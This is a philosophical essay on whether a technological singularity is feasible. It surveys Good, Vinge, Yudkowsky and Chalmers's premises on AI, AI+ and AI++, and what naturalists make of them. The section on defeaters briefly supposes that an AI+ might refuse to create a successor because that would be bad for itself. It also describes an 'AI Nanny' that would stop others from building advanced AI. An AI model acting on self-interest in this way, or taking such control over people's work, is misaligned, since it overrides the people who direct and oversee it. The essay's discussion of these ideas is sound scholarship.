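# Is a Technological Singularity Feasible? The Arguments Naturalists Give For and Against

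## What the singularity is said to be, and what naturalism holds

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that it breaks with all earlier human history. In the version that philosophers mostly discuss, people build a machine as capable as themselves, the machine designs a better one, and the process repeats until machines are as far beyond humans in intelligence as humans are beyond mice. Some of the idea's firmest believers and sharpest critics are naturalists, who hold that nature is all there is and that minds are part of it. They agree that evolution produced the human mind without supernatural help. Some conclude that engineers can build a mind as capable, and then a more capable one. Others think that this does not follow, or that progress would not become explosive even if engineers succeeded.

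### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at zero, because its value grows without bound as x shrinks toward zero and is undefined at zero itself. The word moved from mathematics to history in one sentence of Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. He does not date the conversation, make clear which of them chose the word, or mention thinking machines.

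The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Humans would need to invent nothing further, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. No one built one in that time, but today's leading AI systems do use large artificial neural networks.

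Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a NASA symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen: computers might become "awake," large networks might wake up together with their users, people might merge so closely with computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge read von Neumann as still having ordinary progress in mind, but he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity and thought that without it we would get only a glut of technical riches.

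The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*, which bases its forecast on a proposed law of accelerating returns. By 2026 several heads of technology companies were announcing that the singularity had begun.

### Three claims that share the name

These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, complained in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people mash three separate ideas into "Singularity paste". His division is still useful. Each idea has a modest and a strong form.

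Kurzweil's idea is accelerating change. Its modest form holds that technological advances speed up further advances, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. People who expect the pace they have seen in their own lifetimes to continue will therefore underestimate future change. The strong form adds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can extend to predict when new inventions, including AI, will arrive.

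Vinge thinks of the singularity as a horizon, a limit on how far ahead we can predict. He argues that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once something smarter takes over the work, the future will differ in kind, not just in its technology. In the strong form of this idea, nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. But a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat most opponents. The strong form therefore seems too strong, since we can know something about the outcome without knowing how a superior mind will bring it about.

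Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky holds this view himself. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a critical mass of uranium, and intelligence rises rapidly until it meets physical limits. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 others, the chain dies out after about ten improvements in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on comes to 10). If the average is 1.1, the expected total grows without limit until something outside the chain stops it.

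As Yudkowsky observes, the modest forms support one another, while the strong forms tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099. This contradicts the horizon, beyond which no such forecasts can be made. It also contradicts the explosion, since minds running at the speed of transistors would not keep to the pace of human engineers. A long record of smooth exponential progress is therefore not by itself evidence for an explosion, and may even be some evidence against one.

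Yudkowsky also wants any singularity thesis to include an argument with premises and a conclusion. The Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had an old definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down, but no conclusion follows from this definition. The intelligence explosion is the most fully argued version, and philosophers have mainly focused on it.

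The singularity also comes in degrees. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity* (2012), the legal philosopher John Danaher puts the positions on a scale. At the bottom is the view that there will be no human-level AI. Next comes human-level AI, then machines above the most intelligent human, which David Chalmers calls AI+. At the top is a full explosion, in which each machine creates a more intelligent successor up to some limit of intelligence or resources. Chalmers calls the vastly more intelligent machines at the end of that process AI++, which is the same as superintelligence. A person can accept AI+ and reject the explosion, but Danaher suspects the practical difference between the two might be small.

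"More intelligent" is ambiguous. Vinge distinguishes a mind that only runs faster from a mind of a better kind, and asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight after a thousand years' worth of thought.

### Four shapes of growth

Whether "singularity" is the right word depends on the shape of the growth. Suppose four quantities start at 1. The linear one gains 1 every year. The exponential one doubles every two years, so its percentage growth rate stays constant. The S-shaped one at first grows almost like the exponential but slows as it nears a ceiling, here 20. The hyperbolic one starts with a growth rate of 10% a year, and this rate rises in proportion to the quantity, so it is 20% when the quantity reaches 2 and 40% when it reaches 4.

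| Year | Linear | Exponential | S-shaped | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 16 | 9.1 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 22.6 | 10.9 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10.9 | 30.9 | 12.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 11 | 32 | 12.5 | no value |
| 20 | 21 | 1,024 | 19.6 | no value |

For most of the decade the hyperbolic quantity is the smallest of the four. Its first doubling takes five years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any finite number of these doublings takes less than ten years in total, so infinitely many fit in before year 10. At year 10 the curve has no value, just as 1/x has none at zero, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The exponential never reaches one, because it takes two years to double whether it is at 1 or at a trillion, and so has a finite value on every date.

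If x is the quantity and k is a constant, linear growth obeys dx/dt = k and exponential growth obeys dx/dt = kx. S-shaped growth obeys dx/dt = kx(1 − x/C), where C is the ceiling. Hyperbolic growth obeys dx/dt = kx^(1+p), where p is any number above zero. If x starts at 1, the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at time 1/(pk). The table uses k = 0.1 and p = 1, which gives year 10. With p = 0.1 the date would be year 100, and as p approaches zero the date moves later without limit and the curve approaches the exponential. So a growth rate that rises even slightly with the quantity is enough to produce a singularity, if it keeps doing so. The rise must depend on the quantity, because a rate that rises by a fixed amount each year produces growth faster than any exponential but no singularity.

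Vinge calls the event an "exponential runaway", which is imprecise. His remark that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale" describes it better, because shrinking intervals produce a hyperbolic curve.

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve that fits past data must fail before the date when it would reach infinity, as some resource runs out and growth slows. An intelligence explosion does not need a mathematical singularity. A steep S-shaped curve with a ceiling far above the human level would be enough, and both Danaher and Yudkowsky allow for a limit in their definitions. It is hard to predict a curve's later shape from its early part. In the example, the exponential is at 2 after two years and the S-shaped curve is at 1.9.

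### Naturalism and its relatives

David Papineau writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007) that the term "naturalism" has no very precise meaning. The American philosophers who adopted it in the first half of the twentieth century, John Dewey among them, held that reality contains nothing supernatural and that scientific method applies to all of it, including the "human spirit". A later version of the entry separates these into an ontological claim about what exists and a methodological claim about how to investigate it. Larvor (2015), in *Naturalism*, finds the label applied to views ranging from a minimal rejection of magic to thoroughgoing physicalism.

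In *Naturalism*, the philosopher of religion Graham Oppy defines naturalism more exactly, with four claims. Only natural things, with natural properties, cause anything. Well-established science is the standard for judging which causes exist. Only organisms that evolved relatively recently, and things produced by their activities, have minds. Nothing is divine, sacred or worthy of worship. Only the claim about minds bears on a singularity. It allows for a thinking machine, which would be a product of evolved organisms, but naturalism in this sense does not imply that anybody can build one. Oppy lists AIs as a controversial case of things with minds, along with human institutions and ant colonies.

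Physicalism is a stronger view. Daniel Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2015), defines it as the thesis that everything is physical, or that everything supervenes on the physical. If minds supervene on the physical, two worlds alike in every physical respect could not differ in their minds. Physicalists can accept that thoughts and societies exist, but they insist that such things are physical in the end, or at least bear an important relation to the physical, as Stoljar puts it in the encyclopedia's current entry.

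A common argument for this is causal. A decision to raise an arm has a physical effect, physical effects have physical causes, and so the decision must be physical. Papineau points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this kind of reasoning applies directly only to things that have physical effects, which excludes numbers, for example. Intelligence is a good candidate for such reasoning, since we recognise it by what a creature does.

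Functionalism, a view only about minds, defines a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. Believing that it is raining, for example, is roughly being in a state that rain causes and that makes one look for an umbrella. Functionalism's main rival among physicalists is the identity theory, which holds that the belief is identical to a certain kind of neural state. Functionalism leads naturally to substrate independence, the claim that the same mind or ability can exist in different materials, such as neurons or silicon. Vinge reports that participants at a 1992 workshop of the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation generally agreed with this claim. He admits that few sceptics attended, given the workshop's title, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks".

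A person can hold one of these views and deny another. Chalmers is a naturalist, at least in the broad sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism*, which list him as one. Yet he rejects physicalism because he thinks conscious experience is something over and above the physical, though laws of nature connect the two. He accepts substrate independence, since he thinks a silicon system organised like a brain would have the same experiences as the brain. A strict identity theorist accepts physicalism but rejects substrate independence, holding that pain is one particular kind of neural state and that a silicon machine therefore feels no pain, however it behaves.

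Substrate independence is also easier to accept for abilities than for minds. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess while running on silicon, and one can accept that without attributing any beliefs or feelings to it. An intelligence explosion requires machines that can design better machines, and it isn't obvious that such machines must feel anything.

About half of philosophers are naturalists. The 2009 PhilPapers Survey had 3,226 respondents, and Oppy reports that 50% of philosophers were naturalists and 73% were atheists. Specialists in the philosophy of religion were the exception, with 20% calling themselves naturalists and 72% theists. In the latest survey, from 2020, 50.2% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward naturalism and 31.1% non-naturalism, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

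The 2020 survey reached a wider population and made it easier to choose several answers, so its match with the earlier result does not show that opinion was stable. In comparable departments, naturalism fell from 49.8% to 43.2% and non-naturalism from 25.9% to 22.7%, with skipped questions and other answers making up the difference. Only 23% of the philosophers invited in 2020 completed the survey, which is another reason not to treat the percentages as precise.

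The survey also found less support for narrower views, with 51.9% favoring physicalism about the mind but only 33.0% favoring functionalism about consciousness. On whether some future AI systems are conscious, 39.2% accepted or leaned toward yes, 26.8% accepted or leaned toward no, and the rest were somewhere in between.

### Four questions inside "feasible"

People who ask whether a singularity is feasible may be asking whether it is conceivable, whether the laws of nature allow it, whether anyone could bring it about in practice, or whether it will happen, eventually or soon. Much misunderstanding arises when one person asks one of these questions and another person answers a different one.

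Conceivability is the easiest standard to meet. It requires only that a singularity can be described without contradiction, and Good's argument seems to do this. The most likely objection is that "intelligence" doesn't name a single quantity that could keep increasing. Danaher, following Chalmers, replies that it doesn't have to, as long as machines have some capacity that amplifies itself and brings with it other useful capacities, such as the ability to do science.

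Many conceivable things, such as perpetual-motion machines, would break the laws of nature. Whether the singularity would do so depends on how it is defined. Growth that literally reaches infinity would break them, but a large, finite rise above human intelligence would break no known law. Some thinkers suspect that the brain does something no computer can do, and Vinge credits two of them, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, with widely respected arguments against machine minds.

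A singularity is harder to achieve in practice, and Vinge describes how it might fail to happen. A minority at the 1992 workshop thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than most people assume, so computers could fall short by a factor of ten billion. If so, hardware progress might level off early in the twenty-first century because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. The world would have very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". This scenario is consistent with both naturalism and physics.

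Whether a singularity will happen is a separate question from whether it can. Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because he expects competition to drive it. He argues that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a claim about human politics, so a reader can accept everything Vinge says about machines and still doubt it. A catastrophe could halt the work, or governments could agree to stop it. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters.

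When a singularity might happen is a separate question from whether it is feasible. Danaher puts the probability of AI+ at about 0.75 but declines to estimate the probability of a full explosion. He also gives no dates, arguing that a thousand years is not long on the scale of history. Good's deadline passed at the end of the twentieth century, and Vinge's falls in 2030. A missed date is evidence against the method used to predict it, but it gives little reason to think that the laws of nature forbid a singularity.

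## The case that natural minds can be built and surpassed

David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) makes the most careful philosophical case for an intelligence explosion. He argues that people will build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that a more intelligent machine will soon follow, and that superintelligence will come soon after. Naturalism strongly supports the claim that a human-level machine is possible, but it gives less support to the claim that machines would then keep improving without slowing down. Much of the disagreement among naturalists is about the second claim.

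### Good's argument in full

Chalmers builds his case on a paragraph in which I. J. Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine, being better than people at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines. Chalmers spells out a step that Good leaves implicit. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is no better than the best machine humans can design. As a better designer than humans, it can design a machine better than that best one, and therefore better than itself. Its successor is a better designer still, so by the same reasoning it can also design a machine better than itself.

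If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines, but their intelligence may never pass a certain limit. In the series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, for example, each gain is half the one before, and the numbers never reach 2. Good also assumes that the first ultraintelligent machine exists. A complete argument therefore needs reasons to think that people can build that machine and that later gains do not shrink in this way.

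According to Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", eight years before Good first described the explosion in 1959.

Good took a physical view of thought. In his 1965 paper he tried to take "more of the magic out of the brain" with a theory of subassemblies, which modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons repeatedly active together form units of thought. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he grants that perhaps nothing is more important than metaphysics, but says that anyone who builds an artificial intelligence will have to represent meaning in some physical form. He did not believe in God, but according to Gizmodo he kept the probability slightly above zero so that evidence could still change his mind.

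### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" more narrowly than most people do, for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is above the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence. His argument, slightly reworded, is this:

1. Before long there will be AI, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, then AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, then AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
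4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which are deliberately cautious figures. In 2010 he said that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He does not count everything that might prevent a singularity, because then the argument would show only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it, which is trivial.

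Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or would produce. He would count a machine that makes superintelligent discoveries as superintelligent, even if it understands and feels nothing. His paper defines AI, AI+ and AI++, although the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a post for the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define them.

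The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). By his rough count, fifteen endorsed a singularity or treated the idea sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it outright. He had laid out his argument in steps so that opponents would have to say which step they rejected. Only three of the seven who rejected the singularity did so in detail.

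### Copying the brain

Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. One concerns brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

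Chalmers's first premise is that the brain is a machine, by which he means a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart or a kidney appear to do. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul steers the neurons can reject this premise, but that objection isn't open to a naturalist.

A brain could be wholly natural and still too complicated to emulate, so naturalism does not establish the second premise. Chalmers argues that a simulation can approximate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and can therefore approximate anything that consists of them. He adds that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no limit in sight. Only this last point bears on whether emulation will happen within centuries, because the argument about simulation concerns what is possible in principle.

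The third premise follows because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. For the same reason, he can set aside John Searle's objection that a program might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose doubt that computers can reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers them by allowing the artificial system to use whatever physical processes the brain uses.

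The emulation argument doesn't require physicalism. Chalmers rejects physicalism but still accepts the argument, because he sees no good evidence that consciousness affects behaviour in ways that nobody could emulate. The argument would fail if a strong form of Cartesian dualism were true, in which a nonphysical mind moves the brain and no artificial process can do the same job. Chalmers thinks the evidence is against this view but doesn't consider the matter settled.

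Several of the 2012 commentators thought an emulation would leave out something essential. Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, Francis Heylighen embodiment, and Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replies that engineers can include these by giving the system a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating the brain's surroundings along with the brain. This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the project larger, which weakens the case for any particular date.

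Arkady Plotnitsky argues that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon. Chalmers replies with a rough timetable, which he calls "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He expects scientists to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its environment. These are reasonable guesses, but the emulation argument does not show that the work will take three centuries rather than ten.

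The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a mind better than ours would require complete knowledge of our own psychology. But a person can copy a machine without understanding it. Chalmers suggests that engineers might first emulate a brain by brute force and develop the theory afterwards, when they can experiment on the emulation.

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, argued that human minds are more powerful than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that AI can never exceed a Turing machine's power. Chalmers doubts that humans have this extra power. Even if they do, he replies, humans are natural systems, so the power must come from natural processes. He sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use the same processes. This reply depends on naturalism, which rules out a source for the power outside nature.

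### Repeating what evolution did

The other argument for human-level AI starts from the origin of intelligence:

1. Evolution produced intelligence at the human level.
2. If evolution did that, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution had no intelligence or foresight. It proceeds by variation and selection, and keeps whatever reproduces well. He thinks people should in principle be able to reach the same result much faster, because they can use their intelligence.

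A creationist would reject this argument, so Chalmers clarifies it by adding that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This is where the argument uses naturalism. Anyone who then denies the first premise must believe in supernatural intervention, some nonmechanical process, or extraordinary luck. Naturalism excludes supernatural intervention but not luck.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pressed this point in their response to Chalmers. Intelligence might evolve on very few planets, but everyone who asks how it evolved would live on one of them. We would therefore find that intelligence had evolved on Earth whether such evolution was common or extremely rare.

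Suppose the universe contains a trillion planets like the early Earth. If intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, there are 100 billion planets with observers. If it evolves on one in a billion, there are 1,000. In both cases, there are observers who can look back on the evolution of their own intelligence, so we can't tell from our own history which case is ours. If the rate is one in a billion, engineers who imitate evolution might have to repeat the process a billion times to succeed once.

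One of two ways to rescue some of the argument is to adopt the self-indication assumption, which treats the fact that you exist as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers. In the example, it would favour, by a factor of 100 million, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this assumption, but it is controversial, because by the same reasoning we could conclude that the universe is crowded with observers before doing any astronomy.

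The other reply is based on intelligence that evolved separately from ours. Octopuses can solve problems, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. We would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses had become intelligent, so this evidence is not distorted in the same way. It suggests that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to an octopus without extraordinary luck. But it doesn't show how hard it was to get from that level of intelligence to ours.

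Even without selection effects, imitating evolution would be slow. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an Alignment Forum page, Bostrom and Shulman found that it would take more than a century of Moore's law to match the computing power of the whole evolution of intelligence. At one doubling every two years, computing power would grow by a factor of about a quadrillion in a century. Chalmers answers that artificial evolution could reach intelligence without repeating natural history. Still, he concluded in 2012 that the emulation argument should be the main one and the evolutionary argument secondary.

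This seems right, because luck does not affect the emulation argument. The brain exists, however improbable its origin was, and copying it would not require repeating the history that produced it. The evolutionary argument establishes that unguided natural processes can produce intelligence, but not how long engineers would need to do the same.

### From human level to beyond it

If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, can they build a better one? Chalmers points out that new computing products quickly make older ones obsolete, and thinks the same would happen to a human-level AI. But this depends on how people built it, so he introduces the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems:

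1. If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If so, people will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will produce AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, absent defeaters.

The second and third premises follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. The usual method of producing human-level intelligence, biological reproduction, is not obviously extendible. People cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing, although they might one day do it through genetic engineering. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because once an emulation behaves like the original, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent.

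The best reason to expect human-level AI is that people can emulate brains, but emulation doesn't by itself lead to anything above the human level, which is a problem for the argument as a whole. Chalmers recognises this and replies that emulated brains would help people find an extendible method. People could run them on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works. This is plausible, but it adds a research project between AI and AI+, and nobody can be sure how long that would take.

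Other methods look more promising. A programmer can improve a program in many ways. Researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it more, and can run artificial evolution for longer or with better rules. If one of these methods produces AI, the step to AI+ is much shorter.

The extension could still fail if human intelligence is at or near the maximum, or if humans are intelligent enough to create their equals but nothing smarter. Chalmers finds both possibilities unlikely. Muehlhauser argues against a maximum in "Plenty of Room Above Us", a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. He calls the human level an accident of evolution, which had to work with slow neurons and skulls small enough to pass through a birth canal. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and machines can send them about four million times faster. When a brain has to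 compute something quickly, it can perform only about a hundred steps in sequence. A machine could fill a building, and engineers can inspect and edit its algorithms in ways that people cannot edit their own.

Some of these advantages do not support AI+ as Chalmers defines it. He treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a machine that thinks exactly as we do but a million times faster would not count as more intelligent. The larger size and the ability to edit algorithms are more relevant because they show that evolution worked under restrictions that engineers do not share. This is a good reason to doubt that the human brain is the best possible design.

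The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. That may be true, but reaching AI+ requires only a small extension, from an average human's level to slightly above the most intelligent human's. Chalmers also expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods, so his argument does not require any single method to reach superintelligence.

AI+ could also arise without human-level AI. People might enhance their own brains with drugs, genetic changes or implants, and Chalmers counts people with sufficiently powerful implants as AI+. They could then look for further enhancements. He suspects this would be only the beginning of an explosion, because biological tissue would eventually limit how fast such people could think.

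### From a better machine to superintelligence

The last step is Good's argument in a more exact form. Call the first machine above human level AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of their intelligence. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, δ is 1.1. Each later machine is one that its predecessor creates and that is more intelligent than the predecessor by at least the same ratio. Chalmers then argues:

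1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. If any machine in the series exists, it will create the next one, absent defeaters.
3. If the series continues without end, it reaches AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

This is an argument by mathematical induction. If a series has a first member, and every member leads to another, then the series never stops. McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit, but, as Chalmers replies, the definition of the series already excludes these because δ is a fixed ratio. It remains open whether such a series would ever exist.

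The argument that each machine could build a more intelligent successor depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine, AI₀, creates another, AI₁, that is δ times as intelligent, where δ is greater than 1, then by the thesis the best system AI₁ can create is at least δ times as intelligent as the best system AI₀ can create. The best system AI₀ can create is at least as intelligent as AI₁, since AI₀ created AI₁. AI₁ can therefore create a machine at least δ times as intelligent as itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so after n generations the machines are at least δⁿ times as intelligent as AI₀.

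With a steady gain of 10% per machine, the forty-ninth machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the humans who started the process, the multiple Chalmers uses as an example of superintelligence. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine is ever more than 22% more intelligent than those humans. Both series begin with the same first machine, so we could not tell from building AI₁ which series we were in.

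The thesis needs to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and only for some type of machine that people can build. It also assumes a sensible scale of intelligence, which for Chalmers means one that fits our ordinary judgments about who is more intelligent than whom. Otherwise, one could make rapid progress look slow by switching to a logarithmic scale, which turns equal ratios into equal amounts.

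The capacity that amplifies itself could be narrower than intelligence as a whole. Programming ability would qualify if better programmers can create programs that are better programmers still. Chalmers thinks the ability to do science is more likely to improve along with programming ability than the ability to be happy is. A machine might become good at creating happy systems without being especially happy itself.

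Chalmers supports the thesis by noting that small differences between designers can lead to large differences between the things they design. Turing's brain differed little from an average person's, yet he helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. The example is suggestive, but the computers Turing designed were not more intelligent than he was. No designer has yet created a more intelligent designer, so the example does not show how large the gains from doing so would be.

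Chalmers's reply to his critics includes a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in Berkeley had suggested to him. A superteacher is a teacher who surpasses all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Since teaching teachers is one such activity, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone believes this, because teaching probably has diminishing returns. No lesson can remove the limits of the pupil's brain. A defender of Good can answer that AI designers can change both the hardware and the algorithms of their successors, whereas teachers have to work with the brains they find. But that is an additional reason, which Good's paragraph doesn't include.

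Chalmers wrote in 2012 that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 responses had focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued against the thesis at length.

The thesis also doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If each one takes two years, 49 generations take 98 years, which is too long for "soon after". Chalmers gets a shorter time from faster hardware. He describes a speed explosion, an idea from Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machines design their own processors. If their speed doubles after every two years of work as they experience it, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months of calendar time, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

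No physical machine could keep doubling its speed forever. By the forty-ninth generation, the machines would be running more than 500 trillion times faster than at the start. But the 49 generations would still pass quickly with a much smaller speed-up. Suppose that speed stops rising after ten doublings, when the machines run about 1,000 times faster than the first ones. The first ten generations would take almost four years. The remaining 39, at about 17 hours each, would take about a month, provided that the designers never have to wait for slower events outside the computer.

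Speed could also partly replace intelligence if the proportionality thesis is false. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if it never had an idea beyond those geniuses, he thinks the gap between it and humans would be at least as wide as the gap between humans and dogs.

### What could stop the process

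Even if machines have the capacity to create better machines, they or their human makers might not use it. Chalmers divides defeaters into two classes. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances:

- Disasters, such as a global war or an accident with nanotechnology, which could end technological progress before anyone builds AI+.
- Shortages of resources such as energy or money. Most feedback loops in nature stop for this reason, but he expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+.

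Motivational defeaters are matters of choice:

- Disinclination, when people or machines do not want to create successors. An AI+ might conclude that a more intelligent successor would be bad for it.
- Active prevention, when governments or other powerful actors stop the work by legal, financial or military means.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. When he discussed them with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the United States would probably not prevent the development of AI+, because a foreign power might then create it first. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would stop others from building AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubts that this would work because an AI Nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence. A more intelligent AI might already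 exist by the time the Nanny was ready.

None of these obstacles is related to naturalism. A naturalist can accept every step of Chalmers's argument and still predict that people will choose not to bring about a singularity.

### Muehlhauser's case to sceptics

Chalmers wrote for philosophers and scientists, while Luke Muehlhauser brought the case to organised atheism, whose members pride themselves on rejecting extraordinary claims. *My Own Story*, in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, describes how he lost his evangelical Christian faith and started a blog, Common Sense Atheism, to explain atheism and naturalism. In 2010 he came across Good's paragraph. He writes that it "ran me over like a train" because it followed from things he already believed. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, found none that convinced him, and later became executive director of the Singularity Institute,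 now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Muehlhauser gives his reasons in *Superstition in Retreat*, from Facing the Intelligence Explosion. People once explained lightning by angry gods and madness by demons, and science replaced these explanations with natural ones. He thinks the belief that no machine can match human intelligence is a remnant of the same magical thinking. He argues that intelligence depends on information processing and that things other than brains can process information, so AI "must come, if scientific progress continues". He adds that for more than 99.9999% of the history of life, no species wrote novels or did science. The fact that only humans have done these things so far is weak evidence that only humans can.

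This is a good argument that intelligence has a natural explanation, and a sceptic who rejects souls and spirits should find it hard to resist. But being able to explain something doesn't mean we can make it. Astronomers know why stars shine, for example, but nobody can build one. On the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, a reader fairly complained that the meaning of "must" in Muehlhauser's conclusion was unclear. His premises support the claim that AI is possible, but to conclude that it will come, he needs a further premise about what future scientists will be able and willing to do.

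Muehlhauser also makes a stronger claim, that his worldview already implied an intelligence explosion. Good's paragraph depends on the assumption that more intelligent machines keep making proportionately better machines. A scientific view of the mind doesn't imply this, so someone can hold that view and expect diminishing returns without contradiction.

He approached other sceptics more cautiously. In a guest post on the atheist writer Chris Hallquist's blog, he set out the issues so that readers could judge claims about the singularity for themselves. Richard Carrier, a historian and prominent defender of naturalism, recommended the post to his own readers as a model of how to approach speculative claims. Some of Carrier's readers were unimpressed. One who had worked on AI for about fifteen years wrote that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could pull up a map but could not explain why driving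 off a cliff might be a bad idea. Another, a programmer, thought AI probable but expected slow, incremental improvement.

### What has happened since

Recent progress has strengthened the premise that there will be AI more than any other premise in the argument. In 2010 Chalmers believed that software was the main obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Today an ordinary chatbot can explain why nobody should drive off a cliff, and AI systems write working software and prove mathematical theorems. They outperform the average person at mathematics and programming but not at much physical work, so whether they already count as AI in Chalmers's sense depends on how one weighs their abilities. Either way, it is much harder than it was in 2010 to believe that human-level AI is centuries away.

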